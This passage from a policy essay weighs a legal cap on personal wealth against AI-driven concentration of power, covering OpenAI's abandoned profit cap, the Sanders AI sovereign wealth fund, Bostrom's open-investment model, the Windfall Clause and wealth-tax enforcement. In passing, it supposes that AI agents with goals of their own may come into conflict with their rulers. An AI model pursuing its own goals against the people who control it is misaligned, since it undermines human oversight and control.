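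Claassen and Robeyns would like to go further. They ask why citizens, workers or a foundation shouldn't hold the votes as well, once the profits belong to them. Transferring the votes would address the concern about AI more directly, but it would also remove the founder control that their original proposal protects. A law could phase in the transfer, so that founders kept control of small companies and shared it as those companies became powerful. Founders would then have less freedom to make unpopular bets with enormous sums, which is partly the purpose of a cap.

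Another reader argued that founders who keep the votes without the profits would become managers nobody could dismiss. They would have little reason to increase the company's value, so investors might not buy its shares. Claassen and Robeyns note that Meta attracts investors who have little say. But those investors know that Zuckerberg still loses billions when the share price falls. A founder whose stake was worth more than the cap even after the price fell would lose nothing.

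### Whether founders would still bother

Annemarie van Gaal, a Dutch businesswoman and columnist quoted by Claassen and Robeyns, doubts that top entrepreneurs would sacrifice years of their lives if they knew there was a limit to their success. People also take risks for other reasons, such as curiosity, reputation or a wish to beat a rival. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares and still work. But they choose where that money goes, and may value this choice almost as much as spending the money on themselves.

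How much society would lose if founders made less effort depends on how much of an innovation's value goes to other people. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) concluded that innovators keep only a tiny part of it. In an earlier version of the study, he estimated their share at about 2.2% between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity with profits in American nonfarm businesses, reasoning that profits would rise greatly with productivity if innovators kept most of the benefit. He found that most of it went to customers through lower prices.

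On that estimate, other people gain about $44 for every $1 that innovators keep. Supporters of large fortunes can argue that it is reckless to discourage people who benefit everyone else so much. Supporters of a cap can reply that innovators have evidently been willing to work for a very small part of the value they create and might accept even less. The estimate can't settle this because it is an average for whole industries and covers companies' profits. It doesn't show what share the richest founders kept or how they would have reacted to a cap.

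Evidence on taxes bears more directly on the question. In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2021) followed American inventors through patent records from 1920 and matched them with the taxes they faced. Because high-tax and low-tax states differ in many other ways, the researchers compared people in different tax brackets in the same state and year. They also used changes in federal tax, which did not depend on conditions in any one state, and examined what happened after sudden tax changes.

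Inventors produced fewer patents when taxes were higher. A 1% rise in the share of income they kept after personal tax increased patents by about 0.8% (an elasticity of about 0.8). For example, if a government raises the tax rate from 40% to 50%, inventors keep 50 cents of each dollar instead of 60, and patents fall by about 14%. The average quality of the patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, hardly changed.

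Inventors also moved to avoid taxes, but Akcigit and colleagues found that most of the effect of personal taxes on a state came from people inventing less. That matters for a national cap because other states don't gain the inventions that are lost this way. Independent inventors responded much more strongly than company employees. Founders of new companies may be more like the independent inventors, which is a reason to take van Gaal's warning seriously.

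Still, the formula doesn't apply directly to a cap. It predicts no patents at a tax rate of 100%, but hardly any inventors have $100 million, and the rest would face no new tax. The study also concerns income taxes rather than limits on wealth, and it counts patents, not companies. Because it includes only people who obtained at least one patent, it can't measure how many people taxes discouraged from becoming inventors.

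A cap could discourage people whose wealth is well below it, because the small chance of an enormous fortune may attract founders and investors to risky work. The effect would be strongest at the limit, where a founder who reached a cap of, for example, $100 million might retire. Somebody else might take over, so a cap would do the most damage where the founder was unusually hard to replace.

### How to weigh the loss against the danger

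The harm a cap would do by delaying large projects depends on which projects it delays. Baker asks whether anyone would have suffered enormously if home computers had arrived a year later, and most people probably wouldn't have. But a year's delay to a cure for a common cancer could lead to millions of deaths.

A cap would also prevent some expensive mistakes. Baker notes that Zuckerberg spent over $80 billion on virtual worlds that few people used. In principle, more cautious investors would have stopped him earlier, though they might also have stopped some of his successes.

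As a rough estimate, a cap is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing democratic control by more than L/D, where L is the proportion by which the cap shrinks the economy and D is the proportion of the economy whose loss would be as bad as losing democratic control. If the cap lowers annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, the economy will be about 3% smaller after 30 years. If losing democratic control would be as bad as losing half the economy, the cap must then reduce the chance of it by at least 6 percentage points. If the cap instead lowers annual growth by 0.5 points, the economy will be 14% smaller and the required reduction will be about 28 points.

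Nobody knows these numbers, but the calculation shows why a cap that only shifts power from founders to other people would be hard to justify. It would still prevent valuable projects without reducing the danger much. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a very large AI project is both the valuable thing the cap prevents and the source of the danger. Someone who thinks companies are building AI too quickly may count delaying such a project as a benefit.

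### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI is the only leading AI laboratory that has tried capping investors' returns. According to OpenAI (2024), it began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. Musk was still the biggest initial donor, and he reduced his commitment in early 2018, according to Fortune (2019). By 2019 the laboratory's leaders estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion, about 70 times the cash they had raised. They concluded that donations would never be enough and turned to investors.

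OpenAI (2019) called the result a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything more would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would reach the limit only after returning $1 billion. If that stake eventually produced $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive $2 billion.

Employees' returns had caps too. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could have a financial stake, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

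The limit of 100 times applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The post also relays reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap doubles in less than four years and grows sixfold in ten. An investor who had reached the original cap could go on earning 20% a year, so the caps would limit the speed of investors' returns more than the total.

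Even a cap on returns of 100 times the investment can matter to an investor. Suppose a start-up has a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times the investment, a 9% chance of returning ten times, and a 90% chance of returning nothing. On average, investors would get back 10.9 times their money without a cap, 1.9 times with a cap of 100, and half their money with a cap of five. An investor who expected these odds could reasonably refuse the cap of five, even though a fivefold return sounds generous.

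### Why OpenAI removed it

By late 2024, OpenAI wanted to raise far more money and said that investors on this scale needed "conventional equity". Fortune (2024) reported that a cap on returns may already have put some of them off. Investors had just put in $6.6 billion, then the largest venture capital round in history. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming reports, OpenAI details plans to turn into a for-profit company* (2024) reported that they could ask for it back if the company failed to reorganise within two years.

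In a May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published, Altman announced that everyone would hold ordinary shares. He wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. He argued that the old structure had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors.

Competition makes it harder for one company to offer investors worse terms than its rivals do, but it also makes enormous profits less likely. If investors had been sure that competition would keep their returns below their caps, they would have had no financial reason to want the caps removed. Presumably some hoped for extraordinary profits, or had caps low enough that an ordinary success would reach them.

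Advisor Perspectives (2025) pointed out that early investors such as Khosla Ventures had more to gain than latecomers. SoftBank was investing $30 billion at a high valuation, and a cap on returns of 100 times that sum would have been $3 trillion. Such a cap would have been almost irrelevant to an investor like SoftBank, though a single-digit multiple might have mattered.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received shares worth about $130 billion. That was about 26% of the company. The Foundation would receive more shares if the company reached a certain valuation.

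Whether the nonprofit gained or lost financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps on investors and employees had totaled $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration. The table compares what the nonprofit would receive under those caps with a constant 26% of all payouts. It leaves out any extra shares the nonprofit might receive and any dilution from new share issues.

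| Total payouts | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with the shares than under the cap until total payouts reach about $1.35 trillion, and worse after that. The change therefore leaves it with much less money if AGI makes OpenAI extremely profitable, which is the outcome the cap was meant for.

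The blogger Scott Alexander regretted OpenAI's move away from capped investor returns before the company had completed it. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response to Laine's essay on wealth after AGI, he called the capped structure about as socially responsible as an AI company could be. It would have paid investors well without letting them keep nearly all the gains from AGI. He thought people worried about permanent inequality would do better to push AI companies back towards this model than to campaign for a wealth tax, because powerful politicians were already fighting for one and losing.

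Others doubt the cap would have restrained anyone much. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that investors can easily game or bypass profit caps, especially when they have other reasons to invest. For example, a company that sells computing power to an AI laboratory can profit from those sales as well as its shares. Employees can also push a laboratory away from its mission when much of their pay depends on the laboratory's value. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* considers this problem especially serious at AI start-ups because they rely on scarce talent. Weiss adds that unusual structures may drive away the money and people needed for safe innovation.

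OpenAI's experience only partly supports that last point. It raised $1 billion from Microsoft in its first year as a capped-profit company and billions more later, so return caps did not prevent a very large project from starting. But the investors who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 were counting on a reorganisation, so their investment doesn't show that people would have invested as much under permanent caps.

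OpenAI's removal of its cap on investor returns is even weaker evidence about a limit on personal wealth. SoftBank and Microsoft are companies, so a cap on individuals would not have limited their returns. A legal limit would also apply to every laboratory in the country, so investors couldn't avoid it by choosing a domestic rival, though they might still invest abroad. OpenAI's cap was easier to escape because the company could renegotiate it with the investors who stood to gain. The attorneys general of Delaware and California took part in the negotiations and the nonprofit kept control, but OpenAI still removed the cap.

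### Profit caps set by governments

Governments could turn OpenAI's idea into law by capping the profits of any company that develops AGI. They would collect everything above the cap and could spend it on a universal basic income or other public programmes. Under OpenAI's structure, the nonprofit's board would have decided how to use the money, and the cap would not have applied if another company had built AGI first.

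A similar idea, the windfall clause, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. A law wouldn't need the companies' agreement, but it might create more tension between countries, since the government that collected the money might not share it with people elsewhere, even if AI had put them out of work too.

Supporters of a legal profit cap also hope it would discourage companies from racing to build AGI for profit. Whether that is the cap's main drawback or a benefit depends on whether one considers large AI projects valuable or dangerous. The effect would depend on how high the cap was set. An unprofitable company, as OpenAI still was when The Economist published its ranking in April 2026, could spend years developing powerful systems before the cap affected it.

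A profit cap could also encourage a company near the limit to spend more on AI. Suppose the cap is $100 billion a year and the company expects to make $150 billion. It could pay the extra $50 billion to the government or spend it on research and computing power. If the law let it deduct that spending immediately, its shareholders would receive the same profit this year either way, and its executives would have good reason to build more data centres. The cap could therefore make large AI projects larger and give the people who run them more power.

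## Whether a cap spreads power or moves it

Taking money from one person doesn't destroy the power that came with it. If the person with $10 billion has to give up $9.9 billion, some authority must be strong enough to take it, and someone else will own the shares afterwards. Everyone who holds power without being rich keeps it, including company executives, foundation trustees, fund managers, heads of state and any AI system that controls money of its own. Critics therefore argue that a cap would move power instead of spreading it. They may mean any of these claims:

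1. Power comes from controlling an organisation, so a limit on personal wealth hardly affects it.
2. Large private fortunes protect people from their government.
3. A country that caps wealth on its own will lose to one that doesn't.

The first two are hard to hold together. If wealth gives people little power, it can't do much to restrain a government.

### Power without a fortune

The AI industry offers plenty of support for the first claim. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei run two of the leading AI companies without owning much of them. Fund managers have even less of their own money at stake. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which mostly invest other people's savings, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. These three firms would probably buy many of the shares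 that a cap forced founders to sell.

Lawmakers can also design a wealth tax that leaves owners in control of their companies. In The Nation's *AI for the People*, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, supports California's one-time tax on billionaires but would not tax their voting shares. That exemption makes sense if the aim is revenue, but it protects billionaires' control of their companies, which is what worries people about AI fortunes.

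In *Billionaires Are the Symptom, Not the Disease*, University of Cambridge professor Marquis (2026) argues that corporate power is the root of the problem. He considers wealth taxes justified and overdue, but expects wealth to keep concentrating in the same few hands until governments confront corporate power directly.

Standard Oil shows how the two targets differ. When the Supreme Court broke up the company in 1911, John D. Rockefeller became richer because shares in the successor companies rose. A wealth cap would have taken most of his fortune and left the monopoly intact under other owners. For AI, Marquis's target seems more important, since a company with no rich shareholders could still use AI to dominate a market or a government.

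But breaking up AI companies requires politicians who are willing to act against companies whose owners fund their campaigns, so anyone who favors breakups has reason to care about billionaires' fortunes too. Mother Jones' *The American experiment has been infected by oligarchs* (2026) cites a New York Times analysis in which 300 billionaires and their close relatives supplied 19% of spending on the 2024 federal elections, up from 0.3% in 2008.

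Personal wealth also gives its owner more freedom than an office does. A board can dismiss an executive and a president's term ends, but the owner of a fortune can keep it indefinitely and use it for almost anything. Each of the six richest Americans controls a major media outlet or social network, according to Mother Jones, and most of them made their money in some other business. A cap would make it harder to use wealth from one field to gain power in another. It would do little to limit the power of the offices themselves, so the first claim is a good reason to limit control directly, but a weaker reason to leave fortunes uncapped.

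### Fortunes as a check on government

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argued that inequality helps preserve political freedom because dissidents need patrons. A radical in a capitalist country has to convince only a few rich people to fund a magazine or a movement. Friedman's examples of such patrons included Friedrich Engels, who supported Karl Marx. If the state owned everything, the radical would have to ask the government to fund opposition to itself.

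AI could make this more important. If a government no longer needed its citizens' cooperation, private money might be one of the few remaining sources of funding for lawsuits, newspapers and rival candidates. People who aren't thinking about AI make the argument too. In *You Can't Have Both Democracy and Billionaires*, Robinson and Larson (2026) review a law professor's new book arguing that democracy needs the rich. They reply that concentrated wealth destroys democracy.

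Recent American experience mostly supports the critics of Friedman's view. Musk spent almost $292 million helping Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024. Mother Jones reports that the new administration then dropped dozens of investigations into his companies, gave them billions of dollars in new contracts and put him in charge of cutting government agencies, some of which regulated him. Krugman writes in *Against Oligarchy, Part II* that Musk was effectively the country's second most powerful official for much of 2025.

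A book discussed in Chicago Booth's *How ‘Muskism’ Is Changing American Capitalism* describes this relationship as "state symbiosis", in which a businessman uses the government as a source of power and profit instead of trying to shrink it. The New Republic's *The Founders’ Warnings About Excess Wealth Have Come Appallingly True* puts the contracts, subsidies and tax breaks that Musk's companies have received at $38 billion or more. Some of that paid for rocket launches the government needed, so the total measures the companies' dependence on the government rather than favouritism. When Musk attacked Trump's budget bill in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the contracts, and by 2026 Musk was spending heavily on Republicans again.

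One man's career can't establish what rich people usually do, and others have suffered badly for opposing governments. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when he financed opposition parties. The authorities arrested him in 2003 and held him for ten years, and the state ended up with most of his oil company. His fortune made him a target and gave him little protection. Private wealth seems to restrain governments mainly in countries where the courts already restrain them.

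Even then, the number of independent fortunes probably matters more than their size. Suppose a government can frighten any rich person into silence nine times out of ten. If there is one great fortune, the chance that its owner resists is 10%. If 20 people have smaller fortunes and decide independently, the chance that at least one resists is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A cap could therefore strengthen this check, as long as the smaller fortunes were large enough to be useful. Jeff Bezos paid $250 million for The Washington Post in 2013, which nobody could have done alone under a cap of $100 million.

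Companies can also refuse the government. According to The Nation, the Defense Department asked to use Anthropic's Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and Amodei said he would not allow either. He could refuse because he runs the company, and a cap on his wealth would not necessarily have changed that. But if the government kept and voted the shares it collected under a cap, it could eventually choose the executives who decide on such requests. Khanna also points out that other AI companies are seeking defence contracts, so one company's refusal may only send the work to another.

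### The strength of the enforcer

A government that could impose a cap on Musk could presumably impose one on anybody. It could set a high value on an opponent's company and a low value on a friend's, or threaten a newspaper owner with an audit. Whoever won the next election would inherit this power, along with any AI the tax authorities had built to find hidden assets.

But governments are already much stronger than any individual. The American government spends about $7 trillion a year, so Musk's fortune of $890 billion would cover less than seven weeks of its spending. It can also force companies to put its orders first under the Defense Production Act, which Bostrom lists among several ways the government could control private AI developers. A cap with a published limit, applied to everyone and open to challenge in court, might add less to a president's arbitrary power than the ability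 to choose who gets contracts does.

The government's advantage could shrink if private owners acquired very capable AI first, which is another reason for supporters of a cap to want one early. Political spending by the wealthy might also shrink it, long before anyone had a private army. Common Dreams reports an estimate that more than 70 billionaires spent $300 million opposing California's one-time 5% tax, including $102 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. It puts his fortune at $251 billion, so a 5% tax would come to over 100 times what he spent. A cap would take nearly all of such a fortune, so its owner would be willing to spend far more to oppose it.

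### If only one country had a cap

The third claim has several versions. Founders and investors might leave, although Common Dreams' *Pedal to the Metal on California's Billionaire Tax* points out that leaving the United States is much harder than leaving California. Those who stayed might invest less. If the rival country then built AGI first, it might become strong enough to impose its rules on everyone else, and that harm would outweigh the benefit of a slightly fairer distribution of wealth at home.

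There is little evidence that a country that capped wealth would lose ground in AI to its rivals. China, the obvious rival, has restrained its own tycoons. In November 2020, its government halted the stock market listing of Jack Ma's financial company Ant Group shortly after he criticised regulators in public. Four years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek was training models that rivalled leading American ones. That suggests a country can restrain its richest people and still compete in AI. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, who could pay for research without outside investors, so the example also supports the view that large private fortunes are useful.

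Countries will compete over AI with or without a cap. Bostrom expects China and other rivals to pursue their own projects even if they can invest in American companies and trust America to honour their property rights, because they would still fear that America might restrict exports of advanced AI. A cap would have to slow the leading companies considerably to change the outcome of this competition, and most of the money those companies spend doesn't come from personal fortunes.

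A cap could also shift ownership of AI companies abroad. If Americans near a $100 million limit had to sell their shares, foreign billionaires and state investment funds could buy them, because they would have no such limit. An American with $10 billion might be replaced by a foreign prince with $50 billion. The American government already reviews foreign purchases that could give someone control of a sensitive company, and it could extend those reviews to smaller stakes. Extending them would lower the price sellers received, but it would be less drastic than abandoning the cap.

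### The case for markets and democracy

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, Institute for Law and AI, August 2026) argues that markets governed by democracies are the best way to manage a future transformed by AI. It doesn't discuss a wealth cap as such, but much of its argument applies to one. Goldstein and Salib think people who worry about the long-term future spend too much effort imagining good outcomes and too little comparing institutions. They say Marx correctly noticed falling wages and accumulating capital in the early industrial economy but failed to foresee how markets and democratic governments would respond.

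Goldstein and Salib argue that early owners rarely stay dominant in a market. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous initial advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, and an owner who hoards something gives other people a reason to invent a substitute. If a company still has too much power, a democracy can break it up. They also oppose common ownership of resources in space because nobody would have enough reason to use them well. If those resources were divided equally among everyone, a developer might have to bargain with millions of small owners. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, individual, "medium-sized bundles" of property, which a high wealth cap might help to create.

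For democracy, they rely partly on selectorate theory, which explains leaders' behavior by how many supporters they need. Suppose a leader has $100 billion to spend. If 1,000 generals and officials keep the leader in power, each can receive $100 million. If the leader needs 80 million voters, each would get only $1,250, so spending the money on schools or medical research that benefits everyone is probably a better way to win them over.

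Goldstein and Salib apply the same reasoning to a world where one private company owns all AI labour. Its owners would have few votes, so politicians could win an election by promising to expropriate the company and share out the proceeds. Goldstein and Salib accept that this would slow growth but consider it a stable equilibrium.

They also reject the fear that a government funded by AI profits would stop responding to its people, as some oil states have. They point out that the theory behind this fear concerns countries whose income comes from abroad and takes only a few citizens to collect. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would depend on their taxes, and they could threaten to stop production just as workers can strike today. Norway's government has also remained responsive to voters despite its oil.

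Their most vulnerable assumption is that leaders will still need voters. Elections matter because officials and soldiers respect the result. If AI could do those jobs for whoever controlled it, the supporters a leader needed might shrink from 80 million people to a few engineers and executives, and selectorate theory would then predict that the leader would favour those few. An owner of all AI labour might also be able to ignore an expropriation order. Goldstein and Salib answer a related worry by suggesting that AI agents with goals of their own may come into conflict with their rulers. They also suggest, as Trammell and Patel do, that new weapons may make citizens more dangerous to the state, but neither possibility is a comfortable basis for democracy.

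Critics could also question how readily democracies tax the very rich. Goldstein and Salib note that tax rates on the highest earners have stayed high in liberal societies. But Marquis cites an estimate by the news organisation ProPublica that the 25 richest Americans paid a "true tax rate" of 3.4%, meaning their income tax as a share of the growth in their wealth.

Goldstein and Salib take one route from money to power very seriously. If every AI system could vote and its creator could choose its preferences, "whoever could buy the most compute would get the most votes". They suggest denying the vote to AI systems that merely serve a particular person, limiting AI systems' combined share of the vote, or restricting how fast they can reproduce. They would write many of these rules into the constitution. None of these rules would stop someone from using the same computing power to persuade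 human voters.

They insist that defending liberalism doesn't mean leaving institutions as they are. A wealth cap that an elected legislature passed and a later one could repeal would be compatible with much of what they value. They would disagree with the cap's supporters about whether ordinary taxes and antitrust law can limit AI-enabled power in time.

### Who would control the AI companies instead

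Several proposals aim to share the benefits of AI or spread control of it without capping wealth. The table shows how they would affect the person with $10 billion in shares of one AI company, assuming that the company's total value doesn't change and that the government pays for the first two by taking half the company's shares.

| Measure | Who would control the company | Fortune left |
|---|---|---|
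| Universal basic capital | Citizens or their fund managers, with the existing shareholders | $5 billion |
| Sanders bill | Seven commissioners, with the existing shareholders | $5 billion |
| Open global investment | Holders of voting shares, under government regulation | $10 billion |
| Windfall Clause | Whoever controls it now | $10 billion, or less if profits are enormous |
| Giving away 80% | Often whoever controls it now | $2 billion |

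In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals by how much control of capital they give individuals. Philanthropy gives the least. A universal basic income is next, and under it citizens can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund, which owns assets on behalf of a country, then lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital goes further by giving each person assets of their own. The proposal that gives individuals the most control would also give them a switch to shut down or even destroy some of the machines they owned.

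Trammell and Ho offer the last idea partly as an illustration and acknowledge the immense risks of building it badly. It is meant to replace the strike by letting people switch off a factory even when nobody needs their work.

Individual ownership doesn't guarantee much influence. If the government divided $7 trillion of AI shares among all Americans, each would get about $20,000. Few would study how to vote their shares, and if the shares came through an index fund, the fund's managers might vote on everyone's behalf. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic state fund that used its votes aggressively could sometimes give citizens more control than individual holdings would. They are also less fatalistic than many advocates of public ownership, pointing out that rich countries already support elderly and disabled people whose labour the economy doesn't value highly.

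A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would make large AI companies hand half their equity to a public fund, which his office puts at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, June 2026). The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, initially enough for a little over $1,000 per person. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026), though the idea of sharing AI profits has supporters in both parties and in the industry.

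The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics to issue new shares until the fund held half of every class, including any with extra votes. They would have to do the same whenever they issued more shares. This would halve existing shareholders' voting power, so Anthropic's founders would drop from 50.1% of the votes to about 25%. The bill would also require Meta to separate its AI business from the rest of the company. If that business kept Meta's share structure, Mark Zuckerberg's share of its votes would drop from 61% to about 30%.

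Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares, appoint its representatives to company boards and publish their votes. The President would nominate them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to one party. But one party often controls the Senate, the House and the presidency, and it could fill the other three seats with sympathetic independents. With exactly half the shareholder votes, the commissioners could block most company decisions and would need only slight support from other shareholders to impose their own. Their protection against dismissal would last only as long as the courts upheld it.

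Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but his bill may make that difficult. It forbids the commissioners from using their votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how those companies compete. The commissioners could delay one company's model, but they might not be allowed to delay every company's at once.

Bostrom proposes nearly the opposite. Under his open global investment model, one or more private companies would develop AGI, people and governments worldwide could buy shares, and the host government would regulate the companies while promising not to nationalise them or impose confiscatory taxes. He hopes that rivals who own part of a project will be less tempted to sabotage it or race against it. The company and the government would have a "dual veto", since neither could do everything it wanted without the other.

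Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He estimates the Gini coefficient of global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.96 if Americans shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the coefficient is of little use in judging who could win a shareholder vote.

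The number of votes each share carries matters at least as much. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote and the most powerful class carries 1,000. If that class made up only 0.1% of all shares and the rest were ordinary, its holders would have half the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely, but he also suggests that founders and other key parties could receive these powerful shares. A handful of people could then stay in charge even though investors everywhere could buy in.

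The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would measure extraordinary profits against the size of the world economy. A company might, for example, promise to give away half of its profits above 1% of world output. In the competitive future that Goldstein and Salib imagined for 2045, that threshold would be about $6.7 trillion, so AI companies earning $100 billion each would give away nothing. A monopoly that earned $10 trillion would give away about $1.6 trillion, keep the rest and remain in control.

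In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Anthropic researcher Huang and AI governance researcher Manning doubt that companies powerful enough to owe such sums could still be made to pay. They would distribute assets, skills and access to computing power before AI fortunes become overwhelming, as Norway did when it claimed its North Sea oil for the public from the start. Norway now taxes oil at 78% and puts the proceeds in a national fund.

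The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their equity has the least effect on control. Afterward, they could still hold ten times the shares they need to keep their voting majority. The gifts would total about $133 billion at the first day's price, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation's original stake in OpenAI, and the founders would choose who received the money. If they gave it to foundations they directed, they could be influential in both technology and philanthropy while owning far less.

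### Whether these measures would still need a cap

A cap adds least where another measure already limits control. If the danger is that founders will decide whom powerful AI serves, the Sanders bill would reduce that danger more than a cap that let them keep special voting shares. The remaining danger would come from the government, and a cap would not reduce it. Rules against any one person or office controlling an AI company would be more useful against that danger.

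Measures that raise everyone's minimum wealth without limiting the top have a different weakness, since ownership can become concentrated again. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. Trammell and Ho mention that governments could restrict the sale of basic capital, which might prevent this. But the restrictions would have to be permanent, and people who urgently needed money would resent them. A cap on each buyer's holdings would let people sell while stopping one person from buying everything, though companies and funds would need their own limits.

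A cap would be harder to combine with Bostrom's model. He wants powerful people to have a personal stake in protecting AI companies, and someone who had reached the cap would gain nothing if the shares rose further. Foreign investors might also doubt a government's promise not to confiscate their shares if it was taking shares from its own richest citizens. A very high limit, such as 1,000 times average wealth, would affect fewer people and reduce both problems, but investors would still wonder whether it would stay that high.

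Supporters of the milder measures could propose trying them first and adopting a cap only if a few people became too powerful anyway. But by then those people might be able to block it, which is the same problem Huang and Manning see in the Windfall Clause. A legislature could instead pass a cap now that would take effect automatically once one person's share of national wealth reached a set level. Musk holds about 0.5% of American household wealth, so a trigger at 1% would affect nobody today, but he and others close to it would have a strong incentive to get the law repealed before they reached it.

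## How a cap would be enforced

To enforce a cap, a tax authority has to find out what rich people own, value it and collect the excess. It also has to stop people from taking their fortunes abroad or dividing them among relatives, trusts and companies. Wealth taxes involve the same steps, so most of the evidence comes from them. Proposition 40, the one-time 5% tax on billionaires that California's voters rejected in November 2026, is among the most detailed recent designs. Its wording, in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, covers many of the tricks people would use to avoid a cap.

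Suppose a founder's only asset is a 20% stake in a company valued at $50 billion. The table compares a one-off 5% tax on this $10 billion stake with a wealth cap of $100 million. It assumes that $250 million of the company's shares are traded each day, that the founder can sell a tenth of that amount daily without disturbing the market, and that the share price stays the same. It leaves out capital gains tax.

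| | One-off 5% tax | $100 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| Amount due | $500 million | $9.9 billion |
| Part of the company sold | 1% | 19.8% |
| Part the founder keeps | 19% | 0.2% |
| Trading days needed to sell | 20 | 396 |
| Gain from hiding $1 billion | $50 million | $1 billion |

The tax leaves the founder in much the same position as before. Collecting the money above the cap takes more than a year and a half of ordinary trading, and the cap makes hiding money 20 times as rewarding as the tax does.

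### Finding the assets

An AI founder's main holding is usually easy to find. American law requires anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company to disclose it, and private companies keep lists of their shareholders. The wealth is harder to trace once the founder sells shares and buys art, cryptocurrency or part of a foreign partnership. Banks and brokers report dividends, interest and share sales to the Internal Revenue Service, but nobody sends it a list of everything a person owns. In 2021 Congress passed a law that made most companies name their real owners to the Treasury, but the Treasury exempted American companies in 2025.

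Foreign accounts used to be a very large gap in tax enforcement. Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman (2019) matched leaked customer lists from HSBC's Swiss bank and the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca with tax records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. They estimated that the richest 0.01% of households evaded about 25% of the taxes they owed, whereas random audits had found less than 5% at every level of wealth. More than 100 governments have since agreed to exchange information about foreigners' accounts every year, which has probably made this kind of evasion much rarer. The United States requires foreign banks to provide such information but shares far less with other governments.

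How much wealth people conceal depends heavily on what banks report. In Switzerland, banks don't report residents' accounts to the tax authorities, and each canton sets its own wealth tax. Marius Brülhart and colleagues (2022) found that when a canton cut its rate by one percentage point, reported wealth rose by at least 43% within six years. People moving between cantons accounted for about a quarter of the increase, and house prices for about a fifth. Extra saving could explain little of the rest, so people had probably been hiding much of that wealth.

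Swedish banks did report their customers' assets. David Seim (2017) examined how many Swedes declared wealth just below the level at which the wealth tax began. His estimates imply that a one-point tax reduced declared wealth by only 0.1% to 0.3%, mostly because people understated assets they reported themselves. His method detects quick reactions near the threshold and would miss a family that moved its fortune over many years, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But the gap between them is so wide that bank reporting probably explains a good part of it.

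### Putting a value on a company

Listed shares have a market price. For a private company, Proposition 40 would have started from its book value, which is its assets minus its debts according to its accounts:

value of the stake = (book value + 7.5 × average annual profit) × percentage owned

If the founder's company had a book value of $4 billion and was losing money, the formula would count its profit as zero and value the 20% stake at $800 million. That is below the $1 billion threshold, so the founder would owe nothing. The drafters therefore required the company to be valued at no less than investors had valued it in any funding round within two years, unless the owner had very strong evidence that this was too high. If investors had just valued the company at $50 billion, the stake would be worth $10 billion. Under a cap, such a price could cost an owner billions of dollars, so the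 owner would have a strong reason to avoid setting one, for example by borrowing instead of selling shares.

Partial stakes cause further disputes over value. A buyer will often pay less for 20% of a private company than a fifth of the price of the whole company, because a minority owner can't control it. Families sometimes create such discounts deliberately by putting shares into a partnership. Proposition 40 banned the discounts but also required appraisers to use the price a willing buyer would pay. The valuation firm Stout called this combination a "conceptual collision".

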